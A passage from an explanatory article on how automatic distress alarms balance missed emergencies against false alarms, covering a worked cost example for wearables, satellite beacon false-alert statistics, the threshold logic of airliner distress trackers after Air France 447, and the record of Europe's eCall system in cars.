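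LookOut waited for confirmation before acting, and if the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and vanished. That is reasonable for a calendar. After a crash, however, silence is evidence of injury, because injured people are less able to answer. Suppose the wearable asks its owner after each trigger, and the answers over ten million device-days are as follows (these numbers are invented too).

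| | "I'm fine" | "Send help" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 real emergencies | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| 1,000 false triggers | 800 | 10 | 190 |

The probability of an emergency is 8% before the device asks, and rises to 19% (45 out of 235) if nobody answers. The five people who say they are fine when they are not might be dazed or embarrassed, or somebody else might have pressed the button.

Write R for the real emergencies and F for the false triggers, each with the answer attached, and let C_D be the harm done by the delay while the device waits. A countdown with veto beats immediate sending when the false alarms it prevents are worth more than the wrongful cancellations and the delay:

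F_fine × C_F > R_fine × C_M + (R_help + R_silent) × C_D.

If the delay does 1% as much harm as a miss, this becomes 800 × C_F > 5.85 × C_M, so the countdown is better if a miss is less than about 137 times as bad as a false alarm. Wrongful cancellations account for nearly all of the 5.85. Without them the limit would be close to 900, so making it harder to cancel by mistake may matter more than shortening the countdown by a few seconds.

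Confirmation first beats immediate sending when

(F_fine + F_silent) × C_F > (R_fine + R_silent) × C_M + R_help × C_D

or 990 × C_F > 50.4 × C_M, which holds only if a miss costs less than about 20 times as much as a false alarm.

The countdown and confirmation first treat everyone who answers in the same way, so those people drop out of the comparison between them. The countdown is better when

R_silent × (C_M − C_D) > F_silent × C_F.

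This is the original threshold, applied only to people who don't answer. Here the countdown is better if a miss is more than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The table gives total harm in units of one false alarm. It leaves out the ten emergencies that the sensors don't detect under any design.

| Design | False alarms | Detected emergencies then missed | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 100 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 |
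|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 0 | 90 | 900 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Confirmation first | 10 | 50 | 514 | 5,050 | 50,410 |
| Countdown with veto | 200 | 5 | 259 | 785 | 6,050 |
| Immediate sending | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Requiring confirmation first gives the highest positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real), at 80%, compared with 30% for the countdown and 8% for immediate sending. A manufacturer that judged its product only by this measure would require confirmation, even though no alarm would then be sent for more than half of the people the sensors had correctly found to be in trouble.

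*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) reaches a similar result for cars that either warn an inattentive driver or brake by themselves. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly judges the traffic to be unsafe and correctly notices that the driver is doing nothing. A warning also requires the driver to respond, so it can't be more likely than braking to prevent the accident. But needless braking does more harm than a needless warning, because another car may hit the braking car from behind. An earlier probabilistic analysis, *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* (Inagaki, 1995), concluded that it is unwise to insist on human control in every situation.

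Requiring confirmation first adds the same extra factor, and its effect is worse than in the case of a distracted driver. A driver's distraction has little to do with how bad the crash would be, but after a crash, the worst injuries are the most likely to stop a person from answering. Waiting for confirmation is therefore most likely to miss the most serious cases, so the comparison should use a C_M higher than the average.

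A single device could also use more than one design. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and people answer as in the example, Horvitz's two thresholds fall at about a 0.2% and an 11% probability of an emergency. The device would do nothing below 0.2%, start a countdown between 0.2% and 11%, and send at once above 11%. This assumes that people answer in the same proportions however strong the evidence is, but more of them would probably be silent after a violent crash.

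### Objections to weighing costs

The formula adds together costs that fall on different people. Rescuers bear most of the cost of a false alarm, though it may also reveal the wearer's location to strangers. The manufacturer sets the trigger but doesn't directly bear the cost of misses or false alarms, and it may well worry more about publicity over one missed crash than about a thousand needless calls. Something similar happened with cockpit alarms. Swets and colleagues found that buyers specified a high detection rate but set no limit on false alarms, and the alarms were built to that specification. The formula can't correct this by itself, because a company that enters only its own costs will get a result that suits the company. Regulators can set the values, or they can limit one kind of cost separately. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for AI assistants that choose between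 staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, sets separate budgets for interruption, questioning and privacy costs, so that a large benefit of one kind can't justify unlimited harm of another. Pennsylvania's limit of three false alarms in twelve months does roughly the same for dialling devices.

C_F may also change, because if dispatchers stop trusting a device, each false alarm makes later real ones less useful. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites work by Sorkin and Woods (1985) showing that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Comparing whole policies instead of single alarms takes this into account. Suppose dispatchers respond too late to half of the alarms from a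 device that is wrong 92% of the time, but still trust one that is wrong 70% of the time. Immediate sending then loses 45 of the 90 detected emergencies, and the countdown loses the equivalent of about six. The countdown would be the better choice even if false alarms did no other harm. This result could change a lot depending on how far trust really falls, which would have to be measured.

The calculation also assumes that each device has its own dispatcher. In the simplest textbook queue, with one dispatcher and randomly arriving calls that last three minutes on average, the average wait is three minutes when the dispatcher is busy half the time and 27 minutes when the dispatcher is busy 90% of the time. A false alarm therefore does much more harm when dispatchers are busy. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a related problem, in which several AI agents share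 one person who can answer only one question at a time. They prove that no rule that treats each agent separately is optimal. Their method, which estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, came within 0.07% of the optimum on average in 864 simulated cases.

Those cases had three or four tasks each, while a dispatch centre may serve millions of phones. The agents could also search for answers or do other work while they waited, which a wrecked car cannot. Wang and colleagues note that when only the person can resolve the questions and the agents have no other work, it is optimal to answer the most urgent question first. This suggests having the device use a fixed threshold, with a C_F that accounts for average congestion, and having the centre, which can see the queue, decide whom to answer first.

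Finally, a usable alarm needs a threshold above zero, even though some people hold that a life cannot be set against inconvenience. That view would make C_M infinite and the threshold zero, and since p is never exactly zero, every device would have to call for help all the time. Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some weighing of costs and benefits, and that stating the weights lets other people criticise them. They add that no court has ever said how many harmless patients a hospital may detain to prevent the release of one who turns out to be violent. Setting a device to send only when p is at least 8% implies that a miss is 11 or 12 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one at the company believes that.

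A more careful critic could accept that and still deny that a thousand small annoyances add up to a death, and the formula doesn't refute this. One could avoid assigning a value to a life by fixing a tolerable number of false alarms and detecting as many emergencies as possible within that limit, which Swets and colleagues list as an alternative goal. The chosen limit still implies a value, though. But false alarms can also delay help to somebody else, so both choices can put lives at risk. In the invented example, immediate sending produces 800 more false alarms than the countdown and avoids harm equal to about six misses. If more than one in 137 of those extra false alarms prevented another person's rescue, immediate sending would lose more lives than it saved.

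## How do emergency beacons and airliners detect distress by themselves?

Designers of emergency beacons have mostly accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer emergencies. A traditional beacon transmits when one or two crude physical conditions are met, and rescue services find out afterwards what happened. New airliners carry a more elaborate system designed to detect an accident before impact.

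### Triggers that respond to a jolt or to water

An aircraft's emergency locator transmitter (ELT) contains an acceleration switch. *Aviation Safety*, a 2015 report on missing airliners by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the shock of a crash can activate the beacon, or a crew member can activate it by hand. Satellites pick up the signal, and ground stations work out the position and pass it to the rescue authorities. The switch doesn't depend on the rest of the aircraft, which is useful in a wreck. But it measures only a sudden change in speed, which a hard landing or a knock in a hangar can also cause.

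When a ship sinks, water pressure triggers a release that lets its float-free EPIRB rise to the surface, where sea water activates the beacon by completing a circuit between two contacts on its case. On most models the contacts do nothing while the beacon sits in its bracket, so rain and spray don't set it off. Requiring the beacon to be both wet and out of its bracket prevents many false alarms while missing very few sinkings. The beacon can still send a false alarm if somebody takes it out of its bracket and leaves it in a wet locker.

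PLBs, the personal kind, normally have no automatic trigger at all. The owner has to switch one on.

### Twenty-eight false alerts for each real one

All three kinds of beacon transmit on 406 MHz to Cospas-Sarsat, an international programme that relays distress alerts by satellite. Cospas-Sarsat (2026) reports that 96.6% of alerts in 2024 were false, or one real event for every 29 activations. The real alerts helped rescuers save 3,211 people in 1,171 incidents, about four-fifths of them on land or at sea.

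About 3.35 million beacons were in service at the end of that year. By a rough calculation, there was one real emergency per million beacon-days and one false alert per 35,000. The hypothetical wearable in the previous section gave false alarms more than three times as often, yet 8% of its alarms were real, compared with 3.4% for beacons. The beacons' percentage is lower because their rate of real emergencies is only about a tenth of the wearable's.

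The American figures are worse, and they also show why the percentage is of little use for judging the triggers. *False Alerts and SARSAT Outreach Analysis* (Knox, 2024), a presentation from the US beacon programme, lists 22,248 activations in 2023. Only 360, or 1.6%, were real distress. Staff confirmed 16,582 as false alerts, and the other 5,306 were unassigned, had stopped or were never explained. Excluding those 5,306 raises the share of real distress only to 2.1%.

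| Beacon | Share of registered beacons | Activations in 2023 | Not distress | Non-distress activations per 100 registered beacons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELT (aircraft) | 19% | 11,464 | 98.4% | 7.3 |
| EPIRB (ships) | 38% | 6,759 | 99.0% | 2.2 |
| PLB (individuals) | 43% | 4,017 | 97.4% | 1.1 |

A person has to switch on a PLB, yet 97.4% of PLB activations were not distress, which is barely better than the share for beacons that can start themselves. ELTs cause nearly seven times as much trouble per beacon as PLBs, but Knox names testing as the main cause of ELT false alerts. People put the beacon into its operational mode instead of its self-test, or follow the wrong procedure because they don't know which model they have or can't get its instructions. A perfect acceleration switch wouldn't prevent these mistakes. Knox's figures don't separate the alerts that the switch started from those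 that people started, so 98.4% is not the switch's error rate.

Alert totals depend partly on the receivers. Knox notes that newer satellites have improved coverage and so detect more non-distress alerts. The count can therefore rise even if beacons and their owners behave as before.

Rescue services accept these odds partly because many false alerts take little work to resolve. They must treat every activation as real, but a registered beacon comes with an owner's name and emergency contacts. *False Alerts and SARSAT Outreach Analysis* (Gedney, 2023), the previous year's edition of the same briefing, reports that staff often resolve false alerts before any crew sets out. With 28 false alerts to each real one, sending every alert is worthwhile if a miss is more than 28 times as bad as a false alert. That is easier to accept when resolving a false alert takes a phone call than when it takes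 a night flight over the sea.

### Air France 447

An acceleration switch works only if the beacon survives the crash, and airliner crashes often destroy or submerge it. According to the draft *Minimum Aviation System Performance Specification for In-Flight Event Detection and Triggering Criteria* (2015) from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, the impact can tear the beacon from its antenna, fire can burn it, or it can sink with the wreck.

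Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. According to GAO's timeline, the aircraft sent its last routine position report at 02:10 and crashed about four minutes later. In those last minutes it sent 24 maintenance messages to the airline's maintenance centre, but none was a distress signal. Radio reception was poor that night, so controllers in Brazil and Senegal thought it normal not to hear from the crew. More than nine hours passed before search aircraft took off.

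The aircraft had been reporting its position about every ten minutes, so the search area was a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles, covering more than 17,000 square kilometres. Finding and recovering the flight recorders took almost two years and cost about $40 million, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2015), a letter from the US accident investigator. An alert sent before impact may not have saved anyone aboard, but nobody on shore knew that during the nine hours, and survivors of a gentler ditching would have waited just as long.

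France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, brought together a working group of more than 120 people from manufacturers, regulators, satellite companies and other investigators. The BEA's *Triggered Transmission of Flight Data Working Group Report* (2011) describes the approach airliners now use. Equipment on board monitors the flight data for signs that an accident is likely, then transmits until the emergency ends or the aircraft hits the surface.

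The group first studied how often an aircraft would have to transmit its position. According to the NTSB, the group examined 44 accidents and found that one report a minute would have put the last reported position within 6 nautical miles of the impact in 95% of them. A circle with that radius covers about 2% of the area that searchers faced in 2009.

It then tested possible triggers on recordings of accidents, incidents and normal flights. *Narrowing the Search* (Werfelman, 2012) quotes its conclusion that criteria using a limited set of flight parameters could detect every accident and incident. EUROCAE's draft lists the recordings of 44 accidents and 24 incidents, from which investigators had removed dates and positions. In 19 of the accidents the crew lost control, and in 13 they flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. The draft adds that adjusting the same criteria would produce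 "close to no nuisance transmission", meaning almost no false alarms.

Detecting 68 out of 68 events is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with missing up to about 4% of similar events, and more if the group chose its thresholds using these same flights. The false alarm result is harder to judge because "close to no" is not a rate. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so logic that triggered falsely once in a million flights would still send dozens of false alerts annually. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million flights without a false trigger.

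The group counted an alert from any of the 24 incident aircraft as a success, even though none of them crashed. EUROCAE's draft likewise defines the condition to be detected as one that would probably lead to an accident "if left uncorrected". A genuine alert can therefore be followed by a safe landing, which is never the case with a beacon that activates only on impact.

### From a recommendation to a rule

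The BEA recommended that regulators make triggered transmission mandatory for passenger flights over sea and remote areas. Then Malaysia Airlines 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard. Its communications equipment stopped working early in the flight, but exchanges with a satellite showed that the aircraft flew on for hours. GAO found that the rescue coordination centre in Kuala Lumpur sent its first distress message more than five hours after controllers should have heard from the crew. A system that relied on the aircraft's ordinary electronics would have failed with them, so ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, proposed a tamper-proof distress tracker independent of the aircraft's power.

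Manufacturers told GAO they worried that automatic triggers would go off in non-emergencies and prompt expensive mid-ocean searches. A trade association and a manufacturer also objected to equipment that a pilot cannot turn off. In 2013, for example, an ELT's lithium battery, which lets the beacon work when everything else has failed, caused a fire that damaged an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 787.

ICAO went ahead with the rule, which is section 6.18 of Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention. Cospas-Sarsat's *Implementación del transmisor de localización de emergencia* (2025), a paper for ICAO's assembly, describes its terms. Since 1 January 2025, an aeroplane in distress must autonomously transmit information from which others can determine its position at least once a minute. The rule covers aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg whose individual certificate of airworthiness dates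 from 2024 or later. Older airliners are exempt and will be flying for decades.

The rule lets operators choose their equipment, and most use an ELT(DT). Airbus' *Safety Innovation #12* describes the version on its aircraft, which has a distress-detection algorithm in the avionics computers and a separate beacon with its own battery and GPS receiver.

### The trigger conditions

EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Specification* (2016), ED-237, is the finished standard for the detection logic. The 2015 draft lists five scenarios that the logic should cover at a minimum: an unusual attitude, an unusual speed, an unintended approach to the ground, the loss of thrust on all engines, and anything in flight that disables the detection logic.

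The draft also contains two sample sets of thresholds for large aeroplanes, most of which appear below. These values are not binding, and manufacturers may choose different numbers for different aircraft.

| Condition | Looser draft example | Persistence time | Stricter draft example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Over 50°, or over 45° while rolling faster than 10° a second | 2 s | Over 60°, or over 45° and still increasing faster than 10° a second |
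| Pitch | Nose more than 30° up or 20° down, or less than that but moving further at over 3° a second | 2 s | Same |
| Stall | Stall warning | 1 s | Same |
| Low airspeed | Below 100 knots and more than 100 feet up | 2 s | Below 100 knots in flight |
| Vertical speed | Over 9,000 feet a minute | 2 s | Over 10,000 feet a minute |
| Excessive airspeed | Over 400 knots, or an overspeed warning below 15,000 feet | 2 s | Beyond the aircraft's design diving speed |
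| Acceleration | Above 2.6 g or below −1.1 g vertically, or above 0.25 g sideways | 2 s | Same vertically; above 0.4 g sideways |
| Ground proximity | Any warning or alert | 1 s | Only "pull up" |
| Collision avoidance | An instruction to avoid another aircraft | 1 s | Same |
| Cabin altitude | Warning of low cabin pressure | 10 s | Not included |

The persistence time filters out brief readings caused by, for example, a gust or a bad sensor sample. It is longest for cabin altitude, where a delay of a few seconds matters least. The stricter example gives no persistence times and uses higher thresholds instead.

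The two versions of the bank condition treat roll direction differently. The looser example counts roll rate in either direction, so a pilot who rolls briskly back towards level from a steep bank can satisfy the condition. The stricter example multiplies bank by roll rate and requires a positive result, so the condition holds only while the bank is getting steeper.

Airbus uses a shorter list of triggers. *ADT equipage in aircraft* (Walther, 2024), a presentation by an Airbus certification manager, lists excessive pitch, roll, vertical speed and airspeed, stall warning, a dangerous rate of descent near the ground, loss of all thrust, and excessive cabin altitude. The list omits collision-avoidance instructions, perhaps because crews normally respond by climbing or descending for a few seconds and then carry on. The beacon also starts by itself if it loses all communication with the avionics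 or loses its power supply from the aircraft. Treating these losses as signs of distress is sensible after Malaysia Airlines 370, though an electrical fault can also cause them.

### One upset, second by second

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet at night when the autopilot disconnects. The aircraft is banked 10° to the right and keeps rolling at 8° a second, and neither pilot notices. The table applies the looser draft thresholds and the transmission schedule that Cospas-Sarsat gives for an ELT(DT).

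| Time | Bank | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10° | No condition holds |
| 4.5 s | 46° | Bank is past 45°, but the roll rate is under 10° a second, so the combined condition fails |
| 5 s | 50° | Bank passes 50° and the persistence time starts |
| 7 s | 66° | The condition has held for two seconds; the logic activates the beacon |
| 12 s at the latest | | First transmission, with a satellite position |
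| 12 to 127 s | | A transmission every 5 seconds |
| 127 s onwards | | A transmission every 10 seconds |
| 182 s | | The aircraft hits the sea after descending at an average of 12,000 feet a minute |

The beacon would have transmitted 29 times, the last time five seconds before impact. At a ground speed of 300 knots, the last position sent would be less than half a nautical mile from the wreck. Some transmissions might not get through, because the aircraft could be upside down with its antenna facing the sea. This is one reason to send far more than one a minute. If the aircraft had kept flying, the interval between transmissions would have lengthened to as much as 30 seconds after five minutes. The beacon must last at least 370 minutes on its own power.

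If the pilot had brought the bank back from 54° to under 50° before the seventh second, the aircraft would have sent no distress message. By the time of a recovery at the twentieth second, rescuers would already have had at least two messages from an aircraft now flying normally.

The same seven seconds can be too long near the ground. An aircraft descending at 9,000 feet a minute drops about 1,050 feet between crossing the threshold and a first transmission at the five-second limit. An upset that starts lower than that may be over before the beacon transmits. Airbus therefore still fits an acceleration sensor, in a unit built to survive a crash. Walther gives the accuracy of the final position as 200 metres if the system survives the accident and 6 nautical miles if the accident is not survivable.

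### Who may stop an alert

Walther's presentation uses industry terms that can mislead an outsider. An alert is "autonomous" if the distress logic started it, "automatic" if the acceleration sensor did, and "manual" if a person used a switch. In ordinary language, the first two are both automatic.

An ELT(DT) sends immediately. On an Airbus, the pilots get amber caution lights, a single chime and a message that the beacon is emitting, but no prompt to agree or cancel. They can keep the logic from sending only by correcting the aircraft's flight path within the persistence time.

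EUROCAE's draft goes further by allowing only the mechanism that activated an alert to deactivate it. If the logic started the alert, the logic must end it when it detects a return to normal flight, and the beacon can then send a cancellation message. This restriction is useful because a hijacker would want to silence the beacon, and a crew that had misunderstood the situation might too. The pilots of Air France 447 never regained control of its flight path, and the plane stayed in a stall until it hit the sea. Pilots in that situation could easily mistake a distress alert for another false indication.

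The rule also prevents the logic from cancelling a manual alert from the crew just because flight readings are normal. The logic processes only flight data, and an aircraft with a fire in the hold or an intruder in the cockpit may be flying straight and level.

Airbus says that nobody can switch its beacon off once it is triggered. It presumably means in flight, because EASA tells ground staff to stop unintended alerts as early as possible, and always before the aircraft takes off. Staff should reset the beacon if the distress logic started the alert, and use the ELT switch if a person or the acceleration sensor did.

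### What has happened in service

Airbus delivered its first aircraft with an ELT(DT) in April 2023 and had delivered 437 of them by the end of July 2024. In that time, satellites detected 1,161 transmission events from these aircraft, between two and three for each. According to Walther, every inadvertent transmission started on the ground.

One activation, the first that the logic had ever started in flight, came after the beacon temporarily lost its 28-volt emergency power supply. Walther classes it as a justified alert because loss of that supply is a defined trigger. But Walther reports no danger to the aircraft, and for a rescuer an alert from an aircraft in no danger is a false alarm. So by mid-2024 the system had not yet sent an alert for an Airbus that was about to crash, and the evidence that it would do so still came from recordings of old accidents.

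Walther concludes that the core distress logic is robust because it had produced no inadvertent alerts in the air. If the 437 aircraft had averaged six months in service and four flights a day, they would have made roughly 300,000 flights. Even with no false alerts in that many flights, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 100,000, or 300 a year in a fleet making 30 million flights annually. The record is encouraging but too short to show how rare false alerts are, which EUROCAE's "close to no" also left open.

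It also depends on what counts as the core logic. The software must first establish that the aircraft is in flight, and Walther lists errors at this step among the causes of alerts on the ground. Bank angle and airspeed thresholds don't prevent false alerts if the software treats a parked aircraft as airborne. The other causes he gives are crews and mechanics who switched the beacon on by mistake, maintenance staff who did not deactivate it before starting work, people who did not know how it differed from the older kind, and faults inside the beacon. One faulty unit on a single A320 caused 14 activations in three months. Some airlines had repeated problems while others had none, which suggests that training and procedures made a difference.

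Airbus responded with software changes to the in-flight check, a revised beacon, new maintenance instructions and briefings for airlines.

### The missing fifty seconds

Many of the handling errors probably predate the ELT(DT). The 50-second delay on a traditional fixed beacon worked as an unofficial countdown with veto, because a mechanic could turn the switch to "ON", see the light come on and turn it back before the beacon sent a signal. Mechanics could do this for years without learning that it was a mistake.

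On an ELT(DT), the same hand movement alerts a rescue coordination centre, and EASA warns that even a few seconds in the manual position is enough. The delay on older ELTs did not prevent every mistaken alert, as the thousands of American ELT alerts show, but it kept an unknown number of errors out of the statistics, where they now appear.

Restoring the delay for every alert would defeat their purpose, since the hypothetical upset above lasted about three minutes and a real one near the ground may last ten seconds. A designer could restore it only for the manual switch, and only on the ground. But the equipment would then have to detect correctly that the aircraft is on the ground, and that detection has failed before. Airbus has a horn that sounds if the beacon activates on the ground, so a mechanic within earshot finds out quickly.

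### Newer counts

The Airbus fleet alone produced 588 transmission events between Walther's updates of April and August 2024, or about five a day. In July 2025, Cospas-Sarsat reported about five non-distress activations a day from ELT(DT)s of all makes worldwide. Many more aircraft carried the beacon by then, so the rate per aircraft had fallen if the two counts are comparable. They may not be, because one activation could appear as more than one transmission event.

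Cospas-Sarsat attributes these activations mainly to human factors unrelated to how the device works. In its April 2025 bulletin, EASA attributes them to weaknesses in design as well as handling, and Walther's list of causes supports EASA. Airlines can retrain mechanics, but only the manufacturer can correct a fault that gives a parked aircraft in-flight status. EASA asks operators to report every nuisance alert to the manufacturer and the authorities. European certification rules also require the aircraft to record which condition triggered an automatic activation, so that investigators can identify it. When EASA issued the bulletin, it did not think the problem serious enough for a mandatory safety directive.

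The reporting seems to help. Philippe, in *ELT(DT) / ADT Non-Distress Activations*, describes how the French centre that receives satellite alerts collects activations from around the world and sends them to the manufacturer, which can identify each aircraft from a code in the message. Philippe reports that non-distress activations have fallen in France, especially on final assembly lines, and that investigators have identified the great majority of root causes. However, assembly lines are easier to improve than airline maintenance shops, because the manufacturer employs the people who work on the lines, while the shops are scattered across the world.

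In May 2026 Cospas-Sarsat was still warning that unintended activations "must be avoided at all costs". An ELT(DT) transmits so early and so often that false alerts could overload the satellite system and disrupt rescue and air traffic work. The warning is reasonable advice to mechanics, since an alert from a hangar helps nobody. Taken literally, though, it would justify a beacon that never transmits, and any threshold that gives weight to missed emergencies would rule that out.

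Cospas-Sarsat is also designing beacons that can exchange messages with rescuers, partly to reduce false alarms. In tests during 2024, about 22% of the national contact points that receive Cospas-Sarsat alerts failed to respond adequately, and some never replied. Since October 2025, the programme has also sent positions from ELT(DT)s to a shared ICAO database, where airlines, controllers and rescue centres can look them up if they have registered.

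## How do cars, phones and watches decide to call the emergency services?

A European car calls the emergency number as soon as it detects a severe crash, much as an airliner's beacon transmits at once, but a phone or watch sounds a warning and counts down first. This is partly because a sensor fixed to a car measures only what happens to that car, whereas a phone also detects the motion of its owner skiing, dancing or riding a rollercoaster.

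### What starts an eCall

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758* (2015) lets manufacturers choose which sensors detect a severe accident, and they usually use the airbag system. An airbag that fires needlessly can injure someone, so manufacturers already had strong reasons to stop it firing over a pothole. The same precautions help prevent false alarms from eCall systems that depend on the airbag. ANCAP, Australia's car-safety body, argues on similar grounds that regulators should distinguish between calls made by cars and calls made by personal devices.

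eCall has no countdown. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/79* (2017), which sets out the technical tests, explains that an automatic call helps most in a high-severity collision, where the occupants are most likely to be incapacitated. That is a reason for calling automatically, but it also counts against a countdown, which would delay help for the people least able to answer. A countdown would also prevent fewer false alarms than one might expect. Finnish dispatchers told Mesimäki and colleagues of calls from parked cars that snow ploughs had disturbed and from new cars on their way to dealerships. There may be nobody in such a car to cancel anything. If there is someone in the car, the open voice line lets them explain the mistake within seconds.

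The equipment has to work after the crash it reports. In one test, a laboratory exposes the parts to the deceleration of a severe crash, then checks that they can still determine the car's position, connect to the mobile network and transmit. In another, it crashes a whole car from the front and the side and checks that speech is still intelligible through the microphone and loudspeaker. The rules also require a check that nobody can contact the system before it triggers, so that nobody can use it to track the car.

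The 2018 requirement applied to new types of car, so manufacturers could keep selling older models without eCall. The system also relied on 2G and 3G mobile networks, which operators plan to close between 2025 and 2030. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1180* (2024), types of vehicle approved since 1 January 2026 must use 4G or 5G instead. From 1 January 2027, the same will apply to every new car whose type was approved after March 2018. According to the European Emergency Number Association's *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025), next-generation eCall can send data without interrupting the conversation. The older version sends data and speech over the same audio channel.

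Cars already on the road keep their old modems. Finland's last 2G licences run to the end of 2029, after which older eCall systems there will stop working. Reed estimates that more than four million British cars and vans from 2018 to 2020 could lose eCall when 2G closes, which will happen by 2033. A car without a network cannot report its crash, and the call centre cannot tell that a call is missing.

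### Has eCall saved lives?

Most forecasts made before the mandate predicted a reduction in road deaths of between 3% and 8%. Some relied on judgements about whether people who had died could have been saved. For a 2009 Finnish forecast, described by Mesimäki and colleagues, researchers examined 1,192 road deaths from 2001 to 2003. Two doctors excluded people whose injuries would have killed them even with immediate help, and a trauma specialist reviewed the rest. The researchers concluded that an automatic call would very likely have prevented 3.6% of the deaths. An Australian study using a similar method found five people who might have lived if someone had called sooner, and three more who might have lived with earlier surgery. A Korean forecast of a 6.2% reduction instead assumed that each minute saved cuts mortality by 2%, so its accuracy depends on that assumption.

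Mesimäki and colleagues appear to have made the first estimate from eCalls actually received. They counted crashes in Finland from 2019 to 2023 and left out calls that came through manufacturers' call centres.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Crashes that an automatic eCall reported | 751 |
| Those with a serious injury / a death | 33 / 8 |
| Those in which eCall also saved at least five minutes | 2.7 / 0.6 |
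| People seriously injured in these last crashes | 2.9 |
| Share assumed to have survived because of eCall | 36% |
| Lives saved | 1.0 |

To estimate the time saved, the researchers compared each automatic call with the next ordinary call about the same crash. In 92% of crashes with injuries, somebody rang within five minutes, so almost all of the benefit comes from the other 8%.

Two steps in this calculation are weak. It uses 36%, the share of people killed on Finnish roads who did not die at once, as the chance that a seriously injured survivor would have died if help had come later. That chance is probably a good deal lower. The estimate of time saved, however, is too low. It covers only the 418 crashes, out of 600 matched with rescue records, in which somebody else also called. If nobody else called about some of the others, those could be the crashes where eCall mattered most. Including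 calls from manufacturers' centres could also raise the total, to 1.8 lives at most. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency that commissioned the work, adds that the study did not identify any crash in which eCall had prevented a death.

So "about one life in five years" is best read as "few". Only one in eight Finnish cars and vans had eCall by 2025, and the researchers expect it to have saved about ten lives by 2035. Trafa (2024), Sweden's transport analysis agency, looked for evaluations elsewhere and found a lack of evidence-based studies. A rough Swedish comparison that both Reed and Mesimäki and colleagues cite found no clear difference in response times between automatic and ordinary calls. That fits the Finnish result, because a large time saving in a few crashes would barely change the average.

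### How many eCalls are false?

Automatic calls are much more reliable than manual ones wherever officials have analysed the two separately. *eCall data analysis* (Maas, 2024) compares them using every eCall that reached the Dutch national 112 centre in December 2023.

| Country and period | Automatic calls | False | Manual calls | False | Counted as false if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, April 2021 to September 2025 | 2,905 | 55.3% | 14,024 | 94.0% | the centre classed it as needing no action |
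| Netherlands, December 2023 | 266 | 22.2% | 1,884 | 86.6% | the operator did not pass it to a regional centre |
| UK, 2024 | under 15% of the total | about 33% | over 85% of the total | about 75% | the operator did not connect it to a service |

The Dutch and British figures probably overstate the share of genuine calls. Dutch operators usually pass on a silent call in case the occupants cannot speak, and the call then counts as genuine even if a crew finds nothing. One Dutch car made 23 manual calls within six hours. Operators passed on 11 of them, although Maas concluded from the pattern that nobody had needed help.

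Published European totals combine automatic and manual eCalls. EENA reports that call centres in 15 countries received 356,746 eCalls in 2024, of which 53,682, or 15%, were for real emergencies. Real emergencies accounted for all 18 calls in Malta but only 1.7% of the 15,626 in Portugal. Drivers' behaviour can hardly differ that much between the two countries, so some of the gap must come from how call centres classify calls or from the equipment.

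Most false manual calls seem to be accidental. In Finland, the typical call that operators recorded as groundless lasted 18 seconds, about long enough to explain the mistake. The regulation requires a button that avoids "mishandling", but these calls suggest that many buttons don't achieve this.

A small number of cars make a disproportionate share of the false automatic calls. Mesimäki and colleagues group cars by anonymised model and the year they entered service. Four of these groups, with about 4,600 cars in total, made roughly 790 automatic calls, 27% of all those in the Finnish data. At least 680 of these calls must have been false, more than two-fifths of the national total of false automatic calls. Other models made almost none. The researchers had removed the identity of individual cars, so a few faulty vehicles calling repeatedly could be responsible. Either way, the share of automatic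 calls that are false is lower for most cars than the national average of 55.3%, and repairing a few models might help more than changing the rules for all of them.

In a more extreme example from the Dutch data, three SIM cards made 686 calls carrying meaningless vehicle data, nearly a quarter of the month's total. Maas excluded these calls from the analysis. Maas proposes blocking further manual calls from a device after more than five in 30 minutes, or more than nine in 14 days if none was an emergency. Even then, the centre would block an automatic call only if the device had made another automatic call in the previous 24 hours. This distinction is sensible because someone who has repeatedly pressed the button by mistake can still crash and need help.

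### Predicting how badly people are hurt

Crash sensors also record how hard the impact was and which direction it came from, so software can estimate how badly the occupants are hurt. Engineers call this advanced automatic crash notification. The estimate normally comes from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the crash and converts the sum into a probability.

Kononen, Flannagan and Wang (2011), in *Identification and validation of a logistic regression model for predicting serious injuries associated with motor vehicle crashes*, used US crash records to build a model that estimated the probability that at least one occupant had an Injury Severity Score of 15 or more. This score is a standard measure that combines injuries to different parts of the body. The model's inputs were the car's change in speed, the direction of impact, whether there were several impacts,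 seat belt use, vehicle type, and whether anyone aboard was a woman or aged 55 or over.

A US expert panel on trauma care had recommended treating a severe injury as likely once the predicted risk reaches 20%. By the formula for an alarm threshold, this implies that overlooking a severely injured person (under-triage) is four times as bad as sending advanced care to someone who does not need it (over-triage). At this threshold, the model identified 40% of the vehicles with a severely injured occupant, under-triaging the other 60%, and correctly ruled out 98% of the vehicles without one. If one crash in 50 caused a severe injury, about 70% of the vehicles it flagged would be over-triaged.

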